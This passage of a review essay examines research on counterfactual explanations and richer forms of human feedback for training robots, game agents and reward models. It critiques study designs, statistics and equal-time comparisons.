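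Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can adapt a robot to each user's preferences. However, the participants judged whether a change of scene was compatible with a goal they had read, not with preferences of their own. Owners who have never thought about whether a glass counts as a mug may find the question harder, and nobody could mark their answers right or wrong.

### From diagnosis to retraining

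Peng and colleagues retrained policies, which most studies of explanations do not do. They compared four ways of choosing which features to vary in copies of the demonstration: at random, with the accuracy people had achieved without counterfactuals, with the accuracy people had achieved with them, and with perfect accuracy. They tested each retrained policy on ten new tasks. More accurate feedback led to better policies, but they again show the size of the gain only in a chart.

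No participant trained a robot. An oracle, a source that already had the right behaviour, gave the demonstrations. The retraining used people's answers only as one accuracy rate per domain. If people were right 80% of the time in a domain, the system varied the correct feature in 80% of cases and a random one in the rest.

With this set-up, the second result follows almost automatically from the first. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time after training on copies that vary the correct feature, and 50% of the time after training on copies that vary a random one. If people identify the correct feature 40% of the time without counterfactuals, the average success rate is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66%. If they identify it 80% of the time with counterfactuals, the average is 82%. Higher accuracy must produce a better robot whenever the correct feature makes better training data than a random one.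 The experiment confirms that the choice of feature matters, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if one person diagnosed a failure, gave a clumsy demonstration and then used the retrained robot.

Peng and colleagues also left out an obvious comparison with a system that always varies the feature its own search found, without asking the user. They retrained policies only for tasks in which the changed feature was irrelevant, so this system would have been right whenever the search was right, and would have done about as well as the policy with perfect feedback. The user's answer is valuable when the feature does matter, because a system that never asked would then always be wrong, while people were right 79% of the time. Retraining on those tasks would have tested human feedback much better.

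The claim that the method saves effort also needs a better test. According to MIT AeroAstro, training "consumed less of a human's time" than other methods. Peng and colleagues report no timings, and their participants gave no demonstrations, though one demonstration and one question may well take less time than many demonstrations. The robots were also only simulated, with tests on real ones planned for later. Participants understood the failures better, and simulated robots learned better from more accurate diagnoses, but no robot was trained on a participant's own feedback.

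### Explanations that the user can edit

An earlier system, described in *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), did let real people retrain the agent, a bot that plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* The user pauses the game before a mistake and asks why the bot didn't take some other action. The system compares the likely results of the two actions over the next two seconds. It also shows a counterfactual state, in which one feature of the situation is changed so that the bot would choose the suggested action.

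In one case, the bot runs into an enemy when there are coins above it. The user asks why it didn't jump to the right. The answer is that jumping would not bring it closer to the end of the level, but it would have jumped if a certain nearby square had contained a pipe. This suggests that the bot jumps over obstacles but doesn't treat the enemy as one.

Users can also give feedback by editing the explanation. They can change the important features, the best action or the goal, for example by setting the action to "jump right" and the goal to "kill an enemy". The bot then practises in a small part of the game that fits the description. It starts with the suggested action and then mostly follows its old policy. The chance of a random move is 20% at first and rises by five percentage points after each failure. The bot earns a reward only for achieving the chosen goal. After three successes, the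 system computes a new policy and applies it in every state that matches the features the user selected. This takes 5 to 30 seconds, so users soon find out whether their advice worked.

Thirteen people who were not experts in reinforcement learning used the system to fix three faults that stopped the bot from finishing a level. Twelve got the bot to the end of the level, and fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. Eight made all the changes they wanted. Nine preferred to ask only "why didn't" questions, which let them compare the bot's choice with the action they thought best. When Arzate Cruz and Igarashi asked which part of the comparison was most useful, the most frequent answer, at 39%, was the change in the situation that would have made the bot take the action the person suggested.

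The agent clearly improved in this study because of feedback from real people. However, the study had no comparison group that filled in the same form without seeing any explanations. Such a group might have done just as well, since all the participants had played the game before and could see the bot run into an enemy. The researchers also tried to repair eight bots by changing the rewards and retraining them, which took three to seven hours per bot and did not remove all three faults from any of them. That comparison shows the advantage of local repairs but doesn't show that the explanations helped.

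### Watching what the robot has learned

In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) included a group that received no explanations. They asked 26 people to teach a simulated robot to reach two goals on a grid. The robot learned by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and computes a policy that maximizes it.

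Participants gave five demonstrations at a time. They steered the robot to a preferred goal if it could get there within a fixed number of moves, and otherwise to the second goal. After each set of demonstrations, the robot learned a new policy, and everyone saw the percentage of squares from which it reached a goal. One group also watched five simulated runs of that policy, with successes and failures in proportion to how often each occurred. The other group saw such runs only at the end of the study. Teaching could stop once that percentage passed 95%, or after ten sets.

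The people who watched the runs trained significantly better robots with significantly fewer demonstrations, and all their robots scored 100%. In the other group, six people used all ten sets, and four of them never reached 100%. One participant in that group "saw no change" in the score and gave up. A participant who had watched the runs realized that the robot was "not going to learn from one side" of the grid alone.

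Gu and colleagues also asked participants to predict the robot's next action in five random states, and which goal it would reach, if any, from five others. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of five:

| | After the first set, without runs | After the first set, with runs | After the last set, without runs | After the last set, with runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | 1.54 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4.00 |
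| Goal reached | 1.90 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 4.80 |

The question about the goal had three possible answers, so guessing would give an average score of 1.67. After one set of lessons, participants who had not watched any runs did hardly better than that, even though they had taught the robot themselves. The goal scores leave out six participants because of a data error.

In this study, the person's understanding and the robot's learning both improved, with both results coming from the same participants. However, participants did not rate their own understanding higher, and they were no more certain of most of their predictions. In the ACTER study, by contrast, confidence rose but accuracy did not.

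The robot's score counts a run as a success whichever goal the robot reaches, so a robot that always went to the second goal would get 100%. Gu and colleagues measure efficiency per demonstration rather than per minute, so the time people spent watching the runs doesn't count against the method. On a scale from 1 to 7, 85% of participants rated their experience in robotics at 4 or higher, so they were not typical novices.

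The runs show what the robot does from other squares, but not what would have to change for a failed run to succeed, so they are also not counterfactual explanations. Gu and colleagues describe an augmented-reality system from 2021 that comes closer. It displayed a robot's path with and without something the robot had learned, so that teachers could see the effect of their lessons. Gu and colleagues do not say whether the system made the robots learn better.

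The choice of runs to show a teacher probably matters more than whether they are counterfactuals. In an earlier study by Sena and Howard, which Gu and colleagues discuss, people taught better after seeing runs that showed how far the robot could generalize. Runs from places they had already taught, or had chosen themselves, did not help significantly. Most people presumably picked places where they expected the robot to do well.

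*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) proposes instead picking the runs that would surprise the viewer most. In its example, a delivery robot treats crossing mud as equivalent to taking three extra steps. A viewer who has seen the robot take a detour of two extra steps knows that it dislikes mud, but not how much. The most informative run to show next is one where the robot crosses the mud because the detour would add four steps, since the viewer probably expects another detour. The counterfactual here is the run the viewer expects, which the system has to estimate.

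In an online study of 216 people, this way of choosing runs raised the share of correct predictions on hard tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. The overall effect was not significant. It also took more mental effort. Lee later added tests between the demonstrations and remedial lessons for people who got them wrong. According to AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024), this made people's answers 43% less suboptimal than a fixed series of demonstrations did. The robot's policy stayed the same throughout.

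### Signs that an agent is learning

Trainers can also misjudge whether an agent is learning. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, examined 816 statements by people who had observed learning agents. Many mistook exploration for random movement, or concluded from repeated failures that a robot had learned nothing. An agent's value estimates often improve well before its behaviour does, because the value of a goal spreads back to earlier states only gradually. A trainer who doesn't know this may change a teaching approach that is starting to work.

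Hilpert and colleagues propose to show the trainer a signal they call Insight, which is the average size of the last N temporal-difference errors δ:

Insightₜ = (1/N) Σ |δₜ₋ᵢ|, for i from 1 to N

If N is 5 and the last five errors were 0, 0, 0.1, 0 and −1, the signal is 0.22. Hilpert and colleagues tested the signal on a simulated cleaning robot that collects dirt on an eight-by-eight grid and should avoid vases. The signal was strongest in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot began to earn rewards more often, and later declined in waves. It could therefore give a trainer early evidence that something is changing. They have not yet tested whether trainers understand the signal or teach better with it.

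A large error shows that the agent's estimate was wrong, but not necessarily that the agent learned something. On the grid with ice, the errors from crossing never go away, and their average size stays at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9, so the trainer would keep seeing signs of learning after the agent had finished learning. Similarly, the vases produced by far the strongest signal even late in training. Hilpert and colleagues call this "trauma-like". A simpler description is that the robot rarely hits a vase and corrects only a tenth of its error each time. Ignoring later rewards, an error that starts at 1 would still be about 0.35 after ten collisions.

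Misleading signals matter because trainers respond to them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of these studies, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and movements looked responsive. People still wasted effort exaggerating their demonstrations and adjusting their timing for it.

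Such cues can also help. In another study in the review, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, although it learned only after the session. People who taught it cared more about giving varied examples than people who taught a stationary robot, and their data led to better performance. Because the movement explained nothing about the robot's policy, an experiment on explanations for trainers should check whether any visible response would have had the same effect. Sena and Howard's result is some evidence that it would not, since their participants saw the robot respond in every version and only some versions helped.

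### Explaining a learned reward

When an agent learns its reward function from people, its mistakes may come from that function, and correcting single actions will not fix it. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) therefore explains the reward function itself. Each explanation shows two short stretches of behaviour that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. In the paper's example, a car drives straight ahead and gets 4 points, while in the counterfactual it swerves and gets 2. The reward function might penalize swerving or getting close to the other lane, and a viewer would need more examples to tell which.

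Wehner and colleagues search for counterfactuals with a tree search similar to RACCER's and score each candidate on six criteria. A good counterfactual differs greatly from the original in reward but little in behaviour, is unlike earlier explanations, starts in a state where the agent strongly prefers some actions, is something the agent might plausibly do, and is short. They measure plausibility by how much more reward the counterfactual earns than the original. This favours upward counterfactuals, which earn more than the original. A counterfactual that earns 2 points more scores well on both reward difference and plausibility, while one that earns 2 points less scores well only on reward difference. The swerving car earns less than the original but is just as informative. The weights that worked best reduce this bias by counting reward difference about three times as heavily as plausibility.

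The test used a grid representing a burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. The reward function came from 1,000 demonstrations by an already trained agent. A neural network took the place of the human viewer. It trained on 800 explanations, given as lists of 46 features, and then predicted the rewards for behaviour it had not seen. Its predictions correlated with the true rewards at 0.60 or less. The network learned the most from explanations produced by the tree search and much less from randomly generated ones.

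A person who spent ten seconds on each of 800 explanations would need more than two hours, and could not keep track of 46 features. The criteria that helped the network may also be the wrong ones for people. Giving more weight to brevity made almost no difference to the network, but Wehner and colleagues caution that people can only draw conclusions about a few features at once. They hope that users who discover a flaw in a reward function will correct it with new demonstrations or feedback, but they did not test this or retrain any agent. The study therefore shows an improvement only in the network's predictions. A first test with people could plant a flaw in the reward function, such as points for standing close to the fire, and check whether participants find it and whether the demonstrations they add remove it.

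## Counterfactual feedback compared with other rich feedback

A trainer can tell an agent more than "good" or "bad" without using a counterfactual. In the TAMER extension, a simulated trainer sped up learning by adding a better action to its ratings, but it could have just said "go up". If plain advice works as well, the benefit comes from the extra information rather than the counterfactual form. Direct comparisons of counterfactual feedback and plain advice are hard to find, but experiments with other kinds of rich feedback provide some evidence.

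### What each form asks of the trainer

| Form | What the trainer must know | What the trainer must do | What the agent still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether the last action was good | Press one of two keys | Which action would have been better |
| Action advice | The right action for the next step | Choose among all the actions before the agent moves | How bad the other actions are |
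| Corrective action | A better action at some point in a recording | Find a mistake, then choose an action | How serious the mistake was |
| Relative cue | On which side the better action lies | Choose "more to the left", "more to the right" or "fine" | How far to go |
| Marked image region | Which part of the screen matters | Rate the action and mark the region | What should have been different there |
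| Step-level reason | Which moments decided a preference | Compare two recordings and mark steps in each | What should have happened at those moments |
| Counterfactual action | Whether the action was wrong, and a better one | Rate the action and name the alternative | How serious the mistake was |

A corrective action and a counterfactual action give the agent the same information, because a trainer who corrects an action implies that it was wrong. The choice between them could still matter if people find one easier to give, or if the learning algorithm makes better use of one.

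Karalus describes a method from Guan and colleagues' *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, in which trainers rate an action and highlight the important part of the image. A trainer who highlights only the ice implies that the rating would stay the same if the rest of the screen changed. A system can therefore alter the rest and reuse the rating, much as Peng and colleagues' system made copies of a demonstration. A counterfactual state instead shows a change that would reverse the rating. Karalus points out that Guan and colleagues' method works only with images.

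### Simulated trainers

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, train agents on corrections together with a proxy reward, which is the designer's rough approximation of the goal. The trainer reviews a short recording, picks a mistake and gives a better action a*. The agent then minimizes a margin loss:

max [ Q(s, a) + l(a) ] − Q(s, a*)

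The maximum runs over all actions, and l(a) is 0 for the trainer's action and a fixed margin for every other action. Suppose that, on the grid with ice, the agent assigns values of 5 to right, 4 to up, 2 to left and 1 to down, and the trainer corrects "right" to "up". With a margin of 1, the loss is (5 + 1) − 4 = 2, and it reaches zero only when the value of up is at least 1 higher than that of every other action. The margin loss therefore uses more of the information in the correction than the TAMER extension would, since the extension only adds a rating for up.

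In most of their experiments, the trainer was a trained agent that corrected at most 1% of the steps. In the Atari game Boxing, agents scored 2 with the proxy reward alone, 25 with corrections alone and 62 with both, compared with 66 for the trainer. In Seaquest, the agent that used both scored 1,275 and its trainer scored 1,072. Using both did not always help, however. In Hero, with the smaller budget of corrections, the agent scored 17,863, while an agent that learned only from the proxy reward scored 19,414.

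The method still performed well when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random. But the simulated trainer always corrected the step where, by its own estimates, the agent had lost the most value. People may find that step much harder to spot: participants in the ACTER study identified the faulty action in only about 43% of crashes. Jiang and colleagues also used less skilled agents as trainers, which better imitates a person who corrects the wrong steps, and the learner still outperformed its trainer in most cases.

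A relative cue requires less knowledge than a correction. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), the trainer says only in which direction the agent should change its action, and a neural network φ learns to predict these cues. The system then adjusts the agent's action a repeatedly:

a ← a + φ(s, a)

If a robot is heading 40 degrees too far to the right and each cue stands for 20 degrees, the network should turn it left twice and then stop correcting it. Once the network has learned the cues, the system can adjust actions in new situations without asking the trainer again.

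Schiavi and colleagues tested this with programs as trainers. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 cues reduced the training steps an agent needed by about a third, and the same improvement took five times as many ratings. For a four-legged robot navigating to a goal, 350 to 500 cues were enough, while almost ten times as many ratings were needed. Demonstrations were about as efficient as cues in billiards, but in the navigation task 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough.

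Extra information could explain all of this advantage in billiards, but only part of it in the navigation task. The simulated trainer in billiards rated a shot as good only if it was within 5 degrees of the correct direction. A random shot meets that standard 2.8% of the time, so nearly every rating would be "bad" and the average rating would carry only 0.18 bits. A cue with three possible answers would carry about 1.15 bits, or six times as much, which is enough to explain the fivefold saving. In the navigation task, the tolerance was 20 degrees. By the same calculation, a cue carries only about three times as much information as a rating, yet it replaced almost ten ratings. The rest of the advantage may come from how the algorithm uses a cue, since it can use a direction to improve an action that is still far from correct.

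The step-level reasons that Karalus tested in 2024 provide far more information but brought a smaller gain. The trainer compares two recordings of up to 50 steps each and marks the steps that decided the preference. A reward model learns from the preferences in the usual way, and also from the marks. The system measures how strongly the predicted reward at each step responds to small changes in the state and action, then trains the model to respond strongly at marked steps and weakly elsewhere.

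With 700 comparisons, the simulated trainer could supply up to 70,000 of these yes-or-no marks in addition to its 700 preferences. When the trainer made no mistakes, the marks clearly sped up learning in only one of three simulated robot tasks, and the agents eventually reached the same reward with or without them. The advantage was also significant in several tests where the trainer made typical human errors. The gain may have been modest partly because a mark shows where the difference between two recordings lies but not what the better action was. Another possible reason is that the simulated trainer derived its marks from the sensitivity of a trained policy, which may not match the reasons a person would give.

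### Real trainers

People training an agent may also find one form of feedback easier to give correctly than another. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, asked 20 students with no background in machine learning to help an agent with the mountain car task. Ten rated the car's last action as right or wrong, and ten told it to accelerate left or right. At each step, both groups had half a second to press one of two keys or do nothing. Each key press therefore carried at most one bit in either group, which makes this study a better comparison of forms of feedback than most.

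The students who gave advice were about twice as accurate as those who gave ratings, and they gave feedback on more than twice as many steps. Bignold and colleagues think delay largely explains the gap in accuracy. The right move is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already travelling, so "left" is usually still correct if it arrives one step late. A late rating applies to a different action from the one the person saw, and an untrained car changes its actions largely at random. Advice would lose this advantage in a task where the right action changes at every step.

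The main drawback of advice is that the trainer has to know what to do. The experiment also removed it, because everyone received an explanation of the solution before starting.

The statistics are weaker than the conclusions suggest. Bignold and colleagues set their significance threshold at p = 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of one of their own comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and in the number of steps with feedback are significant, but the differences in the share of steps with feedback (p = 0.11) and in how well participants thought the agent followed them are not. The average participant gave feedback on only about nine steps.

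The study did not compare how well the agents learned. On that question, Bignold and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Griffith and colleagues with a simulated trainer, in which advice usually helped the agent more than ratings did, whatever the trainer's accuracy. But Bignold and colleagues acknowledge that advice carried more information than ratings in that experiment.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a small test with real people, who gave 500 corrections in each of two tasks. On a simulated highway, the agent that learned from both the corrections and a proxy reward crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for an agent that only imitated the corrections. In Pong, the agent used more of its paddle to return the ball than the computer-trained agent did, which they consider more human-like. The test shows that people can supply useful corrections. It did not collect ratings or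 any other kind of feedback for comparison, so it does not show whether corrections are the best use of people's time.

Schiavi and colleagues gave 500 cues themselves in just under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy guided a real robot through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. They took nearly five seconds per cue, whereas people training a bowling agent with Deep TAMER gave a rating about every 0.9 seconds. The comparison is rough because the tasks and interfaces differ. But if a cue takes five times as long as a rating, the fivefold saving in billiards would disappear.

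### The same number of minutes

To find out which form of feedback helps most, researchers should give every trainer the same amount of time and then measure the agents' performance. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this for two ways of collecting preferences in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the standard method, a person sees two recordings and picks the better one. In the new interface, similar recordings appear together in a circular chart, and the person selects two groups and says which is better. Comparing a group of eight with a group of five gives the reward model eight training pairs.

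Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work trained a simulated one-legged robot with each interface. They had half an hour of practice beforehand, then seven three-minute rounds with each interface. Kompatscher and colleagues varied the order of the interfaces and told everyone the goal, which was to move to the right and, in case of a near tie, to stay high. The researchers could therefore count mistaken preferences and score the final policies with a reward function that the learning system did not use.

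| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained policies | 648 | 1,043 |

With groups, participants gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time. The average reward was 61% higher, but not significantly so. Seven of the ten participants trained a better policy with groups, but if the two methods were equally good, at least seven would do so 17% of the time. Participants rated the new interface as more efficient but harder to use, and the one who trained the best agent called it "more cognitively demanding".

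The paper's headline gain of 69% comes from simulated trainers. The simulated trainer that chose its own groups used their true rewards, which a person cannot see. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave every method the same number of preferences in another simulation, self-chosen groups no longer had a clearly significant advantage over pairs (p = 0.08), and algorithm-chosen groups did worse than pairs. So groups helped mainly because they produced more preferences and because the simulated trainer chose informative groups.

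Researchers can compare methods using equal numbers of preferences to measure how much an agent learns from each preference, or using equal time to find out which method a trainer should use. Counterfactual feedback needs an equal-time test because its main disadvantage is the time it takes. Each participant could train one agent with ratings, one with plain advice and one with ratings plus a better action, for 20 minutes each and in varying order. The difference between the last two would show whether the counterfactual form helps. The study would need more than ten people, since even a 61% difference was not significant with ten.

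### Failures as data for a robot's reward model

A trainer can also use counterfactuals to teach a reward model, which then judges far more behaviour than a person could. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so a reward model trained on them has little basis for recognizing a failure. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of failures, all of which they call counterfactual:

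| Source | How people or programs produce a failure | Recordings collected per task | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided | An operator moves the arm through a failure, resets the scene and has the robot repeat it | 5 | Not tested |
| Robot's own attempts | A trained policy tries the task | 20 | Best at 10; at 20, worse than no extra training |
| Human video | A person does the task badly on purpose | 20 | Little change between 5 and 20 |
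| Simulation | A program alters a successful demonstration | 30 | Best at 10; at 25 to 30, worse than no extra training |

The table lists the sources from most to least effort to collect. Collecting one of the robot's own attempts takes about half as long as collecting a hand-guided failure, and human video doesn't require a robot. Once someone has built the virtual scene, simulated failures take almost no effort to produce, and the program labels them automatically. People labelled the rest with scores from 0 (no progress) to 1 (success).

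Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained a separate version of the reward model on each source and used it to improve a real robot's policy on three tasks. The robot succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the original reward model and in 60% to 73.3% with the retrained models. Hand-guided failures gave the best result, but the range is only 36 to 44 successes in 60 trials, so chance could explain the differences between the sources. Part of the improvement came from fixing the reward for cup stacking. The original model gave credit for cups that were already stacked when the robot started, and training with it lowered the robot's success rate on that task from 45% to 5%.

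The experiment does not show that the counterfactual form helped. Only the simulated failures are strictly counterfactual, because the program copies a successful run up to a chosen moment and then changes something, for example by opening the gripper too early. The robot's own attempts are failures that actually happened. With five recordings per task from each source, hand-guided failures improved the reward model most, so the simulated failures had no visible advantage. They looked less like the real scene, though, which may have hidden a benefit of the counterfactual form. Some of the improvement may also come from the successful recordings of these tasks, which the original reward model had not been trained on either.

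It is also unclear why more data stopped helping after about ten recordings per task. Training time increased with the amount of data, so the cause may have been too much training of the reward model rather than too many failures. Realism also mattered more with more data. Plain graphics worked as well as realistic ones with five simulated recordings per task, but only realistic ones improved the model with ten.

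These results on the amount of data come from a benchmark of 250 recordings, not from training the robot. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, the better of the two benchmark measures had a correlation of only 0.40 with the robot's success, which was not statistically significant. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will train a robot well.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

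Language models can now write counterfactuals without a human trainer. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses them to judge pairs of robot recordings, with one model working from text and another from images. When one recording is clearly better, a language model finds a step that made it better and changes that step slightly, for instance by delaying the gripper, to produce a downward counterfactual. The system keeps the new version only if the language model then judges it worse than the original.

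The reward model learns from each pair as an ordinary preference and from an additional loss:

Σ log( 1 + exp( r′ − r ) ) over the changed steps + Σ ( r − r′ )² over the others

Here r is the predicted reward for a step in the original recording and r′ the predicted reward for the same step in the altered one. If both are 0.5 at a changed step, that step contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the model instead predicts 0.9 for the original and 0.1 for the altered version, this falls to 0.37. The second sum pushes the two predictions to be equal at unchanged steps.

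This loss uses the system's knowledge of exactly which steps differ, which only a minimal counterfactual offers. Wang and colleagues tested its value in two simulated tasks, opening a door and picking up an object. Performance dropped significantly when they removed the counterfactuals, and also when they kept them but treated them as ordinary preferences. The second result, from five runs per task, is the best evidence here that the counterfactual form itself can help, because the recordings were the same and only the use of the changed steps differed. The first result is less informative because removing the counterfactuals also left the reward model with less data.

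The altered recordings may be physically impossible, because the rest of the recording stays as it was apart from some smoothing around the change. If the gripper closes too late to hold a cube, the later steps may still show the cube in the air, and the second sum trains the reward model to give those steps their full reward. A simulator could replay the altered action and show what would have happened.

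*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to the reward models used to train chatbots. The system takes two answers to the same question and suggests why the reward model scored one higher, for example because that answer sounds more confident. A language model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the other. The suggestion passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the other's falls. The system also uses these results to train the explainer to make better suggestions.

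Even after this training, the best version of the explainer passed both tests only 48.4% of the time. Another model could predict the preferred answer from that version's explanations 91.6% of the time. An explanation can therefore indicate the preferred answer without naming a feature that affects the score.

He and colleagues also used the explanations to correct the reward models. They identified features that raise the score without improving the answer, such as padding. GPT-4o then added one of these features to answers that people had rejected, and the reward model trained to keep preferring the better answer. As a control, they trained other copies of each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data, which shows how much of the gain comes from extra data alone. The next table gives accuracy in percent on two benchmarks for such flaws:

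| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | With ordinary data | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

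On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, it produced a third or less for the first two models, and the counterfactuals accounted for most of the improvement. The third model, which was the best to begin with, hardly improved with either. Unlike the ordinary data, the counterfactuals were about the kind of flaw that the benchmarks test. To separate the effect of the counterfactual form from the effect of the topic, He and colleagues would need a control with unrelated pairs of answers that show the same flaws. They also did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models.

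### From writing to checking

The strongest practical objection to counterfactuals as feedback is the work of specifying them, but this objection is much weaker if machines can write them. The person then has to check whether the counterfactual is possible, whether it is really better or worse, and whether the changed feature should matter. A simulator can often settle the first question, and also the second if the goal is easy to measure, but the third depends on what people want. In PRIMT and RewardExplainer, language models did all the checking, and GPT-4o helped validate rewrites it had written itself. A model that checks its own work may repeat the mistake it made when writing.

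A person would need to check only a random sample of the examples. At ten seconds each, 300 checks take 50 minutes. If 10% of those 300 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be within about three and a half percentage points of that. But people may be worse at checking examples than at writing them. A check is a yes-or-no judgement, like the ratings in Bignold and colleagues' study, which were only about half as accurate as advice. On average, 66% of the ratings were positive, although a car that picks one of three actions at random is right only about a third of the time. Checkers without a half-second limit should do better, but if they also tend to approve, they will accept false counterfactuals.

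Checking each type of change may be more efficient than checking individual examples. The system from He and colleagues found six suspicious features, and one decision about each could cover a whole set of rewritten answers, though a mistake would also affect the whole set. One of the six features is precise uncertainty ranges, which can make an answer seem more credible than it is. In the example given, the user asks about a model whose accuracy varies by about two percentage points from run to run, so including that range would make the answer more useful. If the checker treated every such range as a flaw, the reward model could learn to prefer answers that omit real uncertainty.
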